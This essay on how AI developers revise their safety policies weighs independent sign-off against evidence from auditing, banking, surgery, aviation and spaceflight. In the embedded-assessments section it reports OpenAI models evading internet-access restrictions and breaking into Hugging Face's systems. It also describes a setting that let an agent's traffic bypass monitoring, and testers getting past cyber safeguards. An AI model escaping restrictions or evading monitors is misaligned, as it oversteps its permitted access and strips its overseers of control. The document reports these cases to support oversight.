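The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting to a delay that nobody outside the company would have noticed. But it responded to a three-day delay by adding about 90 days. It recorded its reason in writing but did not assess how much more dangerous a model could become in the extra three months. A two-week grace period would also have prevented a rushed test.

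In the more serious example, Anthropic announced on February 10, 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic conceded that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had mitigated them.

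Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy took effect. According to GovAI, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year, and dropped Anthropic's commitment to the affirmative case.

The February announcement cannot have been the only cause, because a complete rewrite takes longer than two weeks. Anthropic had also promised sabotage risk reports for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6, so it continued to do some of the work. Still, the company moved a threshold just as it was losing the ability to show that its models were below that threshold, which is when a refinery would most need a hazard assessment.

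### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

Anthropic states more clearly who can change its Responsible Scaling Policy than OpenAI does for its Model Spec. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Responsible Scaling Officer also oversees compliance. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, took the post in 2024. He has the authority to be heard and a large personal interest in the company's success.

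According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company. The Trust can elect a majority of the board, which gives it indirect influence over policy changes.

The Trust's direct powers have grown. Version 3.0 already required the Trust to approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on a comparison with rivals. In April, version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also required the company to brief the Trust regularly. These additions are useful, but trustees who depend on company briefings may hear about a problem only after management has decided how to describe it.

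The Trust can therefore refuse to approve some reports, but Anthropic only has to consult it about changes to the policy itself. A board that wanted to avoid seeking the Trust's approval could amend the rule that requires it. The trustees could respond by replacing directors, but that would be a drastic response to a single policy change. Anthropic could close this gap by requiring the Trust's consent for any change that loosens a safeguard or reduces the Trust's own powers.

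Other checks apply once the policy is in force. According to GovAI, staff can report possible violations anonymously, and an outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. The reviewer can find that the company missed a deadline, but will find no violation if the company has already moved that deadline.

Anthropic made four more revisions in the 134 days after version 3.0 took effect, and published a redline for each. Readers have to combine all four to see the total change since February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes this easier with a section on what has changed since the previous report. The section covers two capability thresholds, the reports' coverage dates, redactions, and governance and review. A similar comparison with the 2023 policy would show how much the policy has changed across all its versions.

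### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI has a more formal procedure for changing its Preparedness Framework than for changing its Model Spec. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees this process. It can review decisions and demand reports from management, and the board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release.

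That gives the committee strong power over models, but it has less power over the framework's text because changes can take effect without its approval. OpenAI's account of how it revises the Model Spec does not mention the committee.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason | For some changes | By theme, in the change log | Usually a short explanation |
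| Hazard assessment before a change | None described | Internal advisers review the proposal | None in the published explanations |
| Approver | A broad group of staff | Chief executive or designee | Board, after consulting the Trust |
| Public record | Dated versions and changelog | Change log | Redlines for most recent versions |
| Expiry date for temporary changes | None described | None | None in the published explanations |

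The lack of expiry dates matters most for OpenAI's competitor clause, which does not require the company to restore a safeguard if the rival later improves. With an expiry date, OpenAI would have to check the rival again after, say, three months.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Microsoft's 2025 framework is the clearest of the four about its own revision. The company's chief responsible AI officer reviews updates before Microsoft adopts them, and staff discuss possible improvements every six months. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review the plan for a model that has reached a warning threshold. Meta's senior decision-makers review the risk assessments of its models, and xAI said it intended to assign each risk to an owner. These arrangements mostly concern decisions about models, and they give an outsider little idea of who could refuse a change to a framework.

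Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, released in August, omitted them.

xAI may have had a good reason. The thresholds might have been too low to indicate real danger, and a company is entitled to change a draft. But xAI did not publish an account of its revisions, so an outsider cannot distinguish a corrected mistake from a limit that disappeared because a product had passed it. A dated form with a written reason, completed before the release of Grok 4, would have settled the question.

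### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organization, scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria. A framework received 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard. One group of criteria covered risk governance, which includes who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

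| Developer | Risk governance score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% |
| G42 | 38% |
| OpenAI | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 23% |
| Amazon | 21% |
| Naver | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Meta | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% |
| Magic | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% |

The median score was 20%, while a company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 75%. This gap was wider for governance than for any other part of the study. Vague thresholds are partly excusable because nobody yet knows how to measure many of the dangers, but banks and airlines have named auditors for decades, so developers have less excuse for failing to do so.

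Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk, and it scored 75% on that criterion. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role and scored 25% each, and the median was 0%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit. No developer promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

#### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues caution that a framework may not reflect what a company does. A developer with strong internal checks gets a low score if its document is short, while one that breaks its promises gets a high score if those promises are detailed. Their example is Grok 4, which xAI released without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), despite having committed to share such results.

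The study also measures whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good. Anthropic scored 100% for specifying how often it tests its models because its policy set both a time interval and a limit on additional computing power. Anthropic had doubled the time interval in 2024, but a longer interval can earn the same score as a shorter one if the policy states it just as clearly.

There are other reasons not to rely on small differences. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by a group that included Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, and scoring requires judgment. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came second on governance. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check it. Their results for Anthropic apply to version 2.2, not the 2026 rewrite.

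The low scores for audits and risk officers are still informative. A company might keep an effective internal auditor secret, but it would gain little by doing so, and outsiders would have no reason to trust the arrangement.

### Meta's content standards

Several departments can review a change and still approve a bad policy. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved content standards that let chatbots engage in romantic roleplay with children. After Reuters revealed the passages in August 2025, a Meta spokesman called them mistaken and inconsistent with the company's policies.

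If that is right, all these reviewers approved text that broke a rule Meta already had. They may have overlooked a few examples in a very long document, or read them and found them acceptable until a journalist asked about them. The drafts and comments that Senator Hawley requested could show which happened.

Several approvals provide less protection than they appear to, because each department may check for a different problem. Lawyers may look for legal liability, and engineers may check whether staff can apply the standard consistently. If three departments each had an independent 50% chance of catching a bad passage, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But if nobody has the job of asking how the passage would affect a 13-year-old, a fourth or fifth signature adds very little. The departments that Reuters listed did not include a child-safety team.

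OpenAI's "broad set" of approvers has the same weakness. A hazard assessment would help because one person would have to describe who could get hurt, which would give the other reviewers something specific to dispute. It would also leave a written record. If Meta's file had contained a page on the risks to children, the public could know whether the reviewers had ignored the problem or never considered it.

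### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new uses of OpenAI's most advanced models. In late 2022, before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft tested a version of the model in India without the board's approval.

In a 2025 book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that nobody told OpenAI's board of directors that Microsoft had skipped the review. The independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. Around the same time, Altman said that the joint safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey's account relies on people who were involved in a bitter dispute over Altman's leadership, so the details deserve some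 caution.

At Meta, the reviewers saw the text and approved it. In Microsoft's India test, the safety board had no chance to refuse, so better-qualified reviewers or a more careful hazard assessment would not have helped. Microsoft could run the test because the model worked without the board's approval.

A drug factory avoids this by keeping a batch in storage until the quality control unit releases it. A developer could similarly use software to block public access to a new model until an authorized reviewer enters a key. Anthropic's 2024 security plans already included a requirement that several people authorize access to a model's weights. A developer could protect the files that contain its reward weights and safety rules in the same way, which would also create a dated record of who changed them.

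Such a lock works only if the company cannot easily open it without the reviewer. It also does not stop a superior from pressuring the reviewer to enter the key, and requiring outside approval may or may not prevent that.

### Legal duties in California and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their frontier safety frameworks at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Large developers must also describe how they decide when to update their frameworks and how their internal governance ensures that staff follow them.

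The law requires a written reason and a record. It does not require a hazard assessment before the change, and the developer may publish its reason after the looser rule has taken effect. The developer also makes the first judgment about whether a change is material. Zhu found that developers did not clearly announce most of their material changes, which suggests that this judgment will matter a great deal.

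The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires somewhat more of its signatories. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. A signatory must keep a changelog that explains how and why it updated its framework, with a version number and date, and must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming the update. It must also assess at least every 12 months whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. This assessment could catch practice drift, because it compares the framework with what staff have done.

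Neither set of revision duties covers a model specification's rules for everyday conversation. OpenAI could change its guidance on self-harm or flattery without having to justify the change to California. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, so the duty to justify changes may apply to that document and not to its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

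Senate Bill 53 could also encourage developers to loosen rules they expect to break. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If the developer loosens the framework first, it only has to publish a justification. California could reduce this incentive by requiring developers to publish the justification 30 days before a looser rule takes effect, which would give regulators and the developer's own staff time to object.

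## Whether independent sign-off slows harmful drift

Independent sign-off means that a change needs approval from someone whose pay, career and information do not depend on the people who want it. No one appears to have published a direct test of whether it slows policy erosion at an AI developer. The closest evidence comes from factories, banks, hospitals and two aerospace organizations, where required approvals sometimes worked and sometimes became a formality.

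### Four parts of independence

Companies often call reviewers independent because they work outside the company, but that doesn't establish who pays them, who can dismiss them, what they may see or whether they can stop a change.

Suppose a developer wants to let its chatbot make one suggestion after a user says goodbye, and asks an outside consultant to review the new rule. If the product team pays the consultant and chooses who does the next review, the consultant has a reason to approve the rule. A consultant with separate funding may still see only the rule's new wording, and not the test results that show which users stayed up later. Even a consultant who sees everything may only be able to advise, and the team can disregard that advice, as OpenAI did with the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o.

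An employee can be more independent than an outsider in some respects. The quality unit in a drug factory, for example, works for the manufacturer but can refuse to release a batch.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain highly polluting plants must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether different terms would make the auditors more honest. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

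- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the readings.
- A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the rechecks showed that their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below it. Under the new terms, the share of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

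Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new terms, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The old system's rules already included safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably did not take all of them.

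Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They had weaker, nonexperimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The trial also did not test a veto, because the auditors only reported to the regulator, which could fine or close a plant.

Rechecks would be harder to apply to an AI policy. A second team can measure the same smokestack a week later and compare the results, but two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a looser rule on self-harm is acceptable. Rechecks would work best for the factual parts of a review, such as how often a model gave a harmful answer under each version of the rule.

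### Risk officers in US banks

Banks also employ people whose job is to limit profitable risks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) scored each of the 74 largest publicly listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) on the strength and independence of its risk management. A company scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its five best-paid executives.

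Companies with high scores in 2006, just before the financial crisis, held fewer of the private mortgage securities that later lost much of their value. They also had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. The published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* extended the data to cover 1995 to 2010 and found that companies with higher scores subsequently had a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets.

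Cautious banks may simply be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. To reduce this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in caution between banks. But a newly cautious chief executive could still have both strengthened the risk officer and sold the dangerous securities.

Adding a committee seems to do less. *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) found that establishing a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. In the paper's theory, such committees are still valuable but should not be expected to make a bank safer. A bank makes money by taking risks, so a good committee might help it take the risks it wants rather than fewer. An AI developer's safety committee could likewise help the developer take the risks it wants, unless the committee's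 written task is to limit harm.

The bank studies therefore provide some support for having a powerful insider who takes part in daily decisions. They provide little evidence about financial independence, because a very highly paid chief risk officer has a lot to lose by angering the chief executive.

### Surgical checklists

A check can work well for people who choose it and do much less once it is compulsory for everyone. The World Health Organization's 19-point surgical checklist requires the team to pause, for instance before the first incision, to confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation. The surgical team confirms these points itself, so the checklist is evidence about required checks, not about independent reviewers.

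In a 2009 study at eight hospitals around the world, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the hospitals introduced a surgical checklist, and complications fell from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements during the same months may explain some of the difference.

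Ontario then required its hospitals to adopt checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The complication rate hardly changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

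The checklist may still have modestly reduced deaths in Ontario, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. That range rules out anything close to the halving of deaths found in 2009. Ontario's death rate was also lower to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

The hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* summarizes an editorial in which Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, found this hard to believe. A nurse can tick every box in a few seconds while the surgeon starts work.

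*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found no consistent benefit from the WHO surgical checklist. But in Scotland, which introduced the checklist as part of a national safety program, deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement over the same years, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is a less likely explanation. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the checklist from that of the rest of the program.

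A developer could get a signature on every policy change without getting much scrutiny. Unless reviewers had to write down what they checked, its records would look the same whether they had examined the changes carefully or barely looked at them.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Under an arrangement Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected these employees, and they reported to its managers. They formally had the authority to withhold approval, but Boeing paid them and controlled their career prospects.

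Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from one sensor. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known of safety concerns without telling the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

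The FAA's own engineers were better protected from Boeing but lacked information. Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016, after the FAA had looked at a weaker version, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. A reviewer at an AI developer could likewise approve a rule and not learn that staff later gave the model new abilities that made the rule more dangerous.

Working for a regulator did not always give technical experts the final say either. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's experts in a dispute with Boeing over how to protect the 737 MAX's rudder cables.

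In late 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer selects to review aircraft on the agency's behalf, and barred supervisors from interfering with these reviewers. Manufacturers still paid the reviewers but had less control over who they were. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes don't show how often delegation fails, because the FAA had relied on company employees for decades and most of the aircraft they helped approve have flown safely.

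### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the investigation board recommended that NASA establish an independent technical authority. It would control the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board had found more than 3,000 waivers for critical parts of the shuttle, and over a third of them had not been reviewed in ten years.

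NASA gave its chief engineer independent sign-off authority. In June 2006, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off the fuel tank again. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that waiting would squeeze the remaining flights into less time before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor did not press their objection because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

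Discovery's safe return does not show that the decision to fly was sound, just as earlier safe flights did not show that Challenger was safe to launch. But the review process had improved. In 1986, the officials who made the final decision never heard the engineers' objections to launching in the cold. By 2006, objections to the flight were on record, and a named person had to explain why it should go ahead anyway.

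Scolese and O'Connor were independent of the shuttle program but not of the administrator, who answered for the whole agency's schedule. At an AI developer, a safety chief who reports to the chief executive would be in a similar position. The safety chief could restrain a product manager who wants more returning users, but not a chief executive who wants the same thing.

### Comparing each change with a fixed baseline

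Even a reviewer whom nobody can pressure may miss a gradual loosening of a policy. Suppose each revision raises harm by 10%, and the reviewer objects only to a revision that raises it by more than 15%. The reviewer approves every revision, and after eight of them harm is 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14 times its original level.

If the reviewers instead compare every version with the original, they flag the second revision because it puts harm 21% above the baseline. The table applies the same 15% limit to smaller steps.

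| Harm added by each revision | Total increase after eight revisions | First revision flagged against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15th |
| 3% | 27% | 5th |
| 5% | 48% | 3rd |
| 10% | 114% | 2nd |

A fixed baseline also makes the increase easier to measure. If a test produces about 100 harmful answers under the original policy, it should produce about 110 after the first revision, a difference that chance could easily cause. After eight revisions it should produce about 214, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance.

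The reviewers may have good reasons to approve a flagged revision, such as a large drop in refusals of harmless requests. They should still compare later revisions with the original baseline. If they replace it with the newly approved version, another 21% increase will look the same as the first, and the comparison won't show the total increase.

Whether independent sign-off slows harmful drift depends more on what reviewers see than on who employs them. An employee with the original policy and current test results could catch an increase in harm that an outside expert who saw only the latest edit would miss.

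### Blocking loosenings or blocking everything

A review can also slow all change without correcting its direction. For example, staff at a developer might propose 20 changes of equal size in a year, 15 that loosen the rules and five that tighten them.

| What reviewers block | Loosenings adopted | Tightenings adopted | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 5 | 10 looser |
| 40% of all proposals | 9 | 3 | 6 looser |
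| Eight loosenings | 7 | 5 | 2 looser |
| 80% of loosenings | 3 | 5 | 2 tighter |

If 15 proposals would loosen the rules and five would tighten them, blocking 40% of each kind stops eight changes, including two that would have made users safer. The loosenings that pass then outnumber the tightenings by six. If the reviewers instead use all eight refusals on loosenings, that gap falls to two. They have to block ten of the 15 loosenings to keep the rules as strict as they were, and blocking 12 (80%) makes the rules stricter.

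A tighter policy is not always better. If five of the 15 loosenings would end needless refusals without raising harm, a reviewer who blocks 80% of loosenings at random will stop four of those five on average. The reviewer should therefore ask for evidence of harm rather than aim for a set rejection rate. A rejection quota would be another target staff could learn to meet, perhaps by submitting a few proposals they expect to lose.

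If only changes that loosen a policy need sign-off, staff have a reason to describe them as something else. The rule suggested for minor edits would help here too, because a change that allows an answer the old text forbade loosens the policy, whatever its author calls it.

### Objections to sign-off

#### Ceremonial approval

Reviewers may approve everything, just as Ontario's hospitals may have ticked every box. A developer could have someone else recheck a random fifth of the approvals, as in the Gujarat study. If a reviewer approved ten bad changes, there would be an 89% chance that at least one was rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The rechecks need to have consequences, though, and the person doing them must be independent of both the reviewer and the product team.

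#### Diffused responsibility

People may check their own work less carefully when they know someone else will review it. Suppose the staff who draft policies catch 60% of harmful changes before proposing them. An independent reviewer who catches half of the remaining 40% would let only 20% through. But if the drafters relax and catch only 20%, then 80% reach the reviewer and 40% get through, as many as before the review was added.

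This risk is real, but ordinary approval by several departments has it too. If the change kept the proposer's name and their assessment of the harm, one person would be responsible for proposing it and another for approving it.

#### Delay to urgent fixes

Some safety fixes are too urgent to wait for independent sign-off. For example, OpenAI's Sunday-night change to GPT-4o's system prompt might have come later if staff had needed to find a reviewer first.

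The simplest solution is to let changes that tighten a policy take effect immediately and review them afterward. Urgent changes that loosen a policy are less common but do occur, for instance when a new filter stops a chatbot from explaining how to treat a burn. A duty officer could approve such a change for a few days, after which the old rule would return unless the independent reviewer had agreed to the change.

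AI developers' launch schedules currently limit outside testing more than outside testing delays launches. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and testers reported. METR had two weeks to test one OpenAI model in November 2025. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK government's testers and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had less than a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

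#### Capture

Reviewers can gradually come to share the interests of the company they review, particularly if they hope for more work or a job there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests rotating reviewers and requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest and to wait before joining a developer they have assessed. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and financial auditors already use some of these measures.

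The usual system in Gujarat also limited how long an audit firm could serve a plant, and the auditors still lied. Rotating reviewers is therefore unlikely to be enough while the company chooses and pays them. Another drawback of rotation is that every new reviewer must learn how the developer's systems work. Charnock and colleagues add that very few people have the necessary expertise, and that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical.

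### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed monitoring entirely.

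A more serious failure followed at OpenAI, whose models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, though they could not question the model involved. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have.

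OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named four organizations:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior.
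- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

#### Can the assessors block anything?

The published terms don't require OpenAI to wait for the assessors' approval, and they describe no power for assessors to block a release, a training run or a policy change. The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can take disagreements over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete findings. The committee can halt a release, so an assessor might delay one by convincing its members.

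The table compares Transluce's position with those of other reviewers.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, usual system | The plant | The plant | The plant, on three visits a year | None; reports to the regulator |
| Gujarat auditor, new terms | A central pool | Random assignment | The same | None; reports to the regulator |
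| Boeing employee acting for the FAA before 2020 | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing's internal data | Could withhold approval on paper |
| NASA's chief engineer in 2006 | NASA | The administrator | The shuttle program's data | Administrator could overrule |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not OpenAI, apart from computing and workspace | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval of staff | Selected models and records | None described |

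Transluce's pay arrangements support its independence. They also meet a condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatures, which opposes any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings. Goodfire's independence is less clear. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's work closely resembles contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests Goodfire values staying separate.

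OpenAI has more control over whether the assessors return. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An assessor who wants to be invited back has some reason to avoid a damaging report.

#### What the assessors may see and publish

Access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before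 a substantive conversation.

Slack messages would be especially useful in a review of policy changes because they could show why someone asked for a looser rule. Employees may hesitate to describe commercial pressure if they know OpenAI will hear of the conversation.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Some restrictions are reasonable, since an outsider could leak a trade secret or personal information. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer should grant any request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should give the evaluator that reason.

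OpenAI may request redactions from Transluce's report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can report what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both organizations may disclose how such restrictions affected their conclusions, so the public could learn that something was left out without learning what it was. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that an attacker could use, but there is less reason for one when the finding is that a written rule has become weaker.

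METR (2026) warned readers not to treat its earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI could legally have blocked METR from sharing conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information, although OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change its conclusions.

#### Findings without a veto

An outside reviewer can change what a company does. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a way around the safeguards against cyberattack misuse in six hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Under a sign-off requirement, OpenAI could not have launched the model until someone outside the company had checked the fix.

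Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluators will create meaningful oversight. Charnock and colleagues consider four ways to handle a serious finding: having no formal procedure, informing a senior employee, informing an oversight body such as the board, or informing the government. None of these is a veto, whereas a US slaughterhouse cannot legally produce meat for people to eat unless a federal inspector is present.

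What assessors examine matters as much as the powers they have. OpenAI's program examines models, training and monitoring. None of the four organizations has announced that it will review changes to the Model Spec or the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could loosen either document without involving them. An Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, requires large developers to hire a third party to audit each year whether they comply with it, including its requirements on their safety frameworks. Neither this audit nor Anthropic's yearly outside review judges whether a framework should have changed.

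### What a direct test would require

A developer that often edits its model specification could test whether independent sign-off slows harmful drift. It could randomly choose half of the specification's sections and require an independent reviewer to approve any change that loosens them, while editing the rest under the usual procedure. After a year, an outside group would compare both halves with the original text and test how much harm each set of changes had caused.

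To test independent sign-off, choosing whole policy sections in advance would be better than randomly assigning individual proposals, because staff who expect a strict reviewer may not propose a weak change at all. A study that counted only refusals would miss this effect. Industrial plants in Gujarat similarly polluted less once their operators expected honest audits.

The developer would need many proposals to detect an effect. Suppose it adopted 15 of 20 proposals to loosen a policy under the usual procedure and 9 of 20 under independent sign-off. If sign-off had no effect, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would still occur about one time in ten. Developers revise frontier safety frameworks too rarely for such a trial. Zhu found only twelve revisions across seven companies. For those documents, researchers would have to compare developers that adopt sign-off with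 developers that do not, and those that volunteer may already be more careful.
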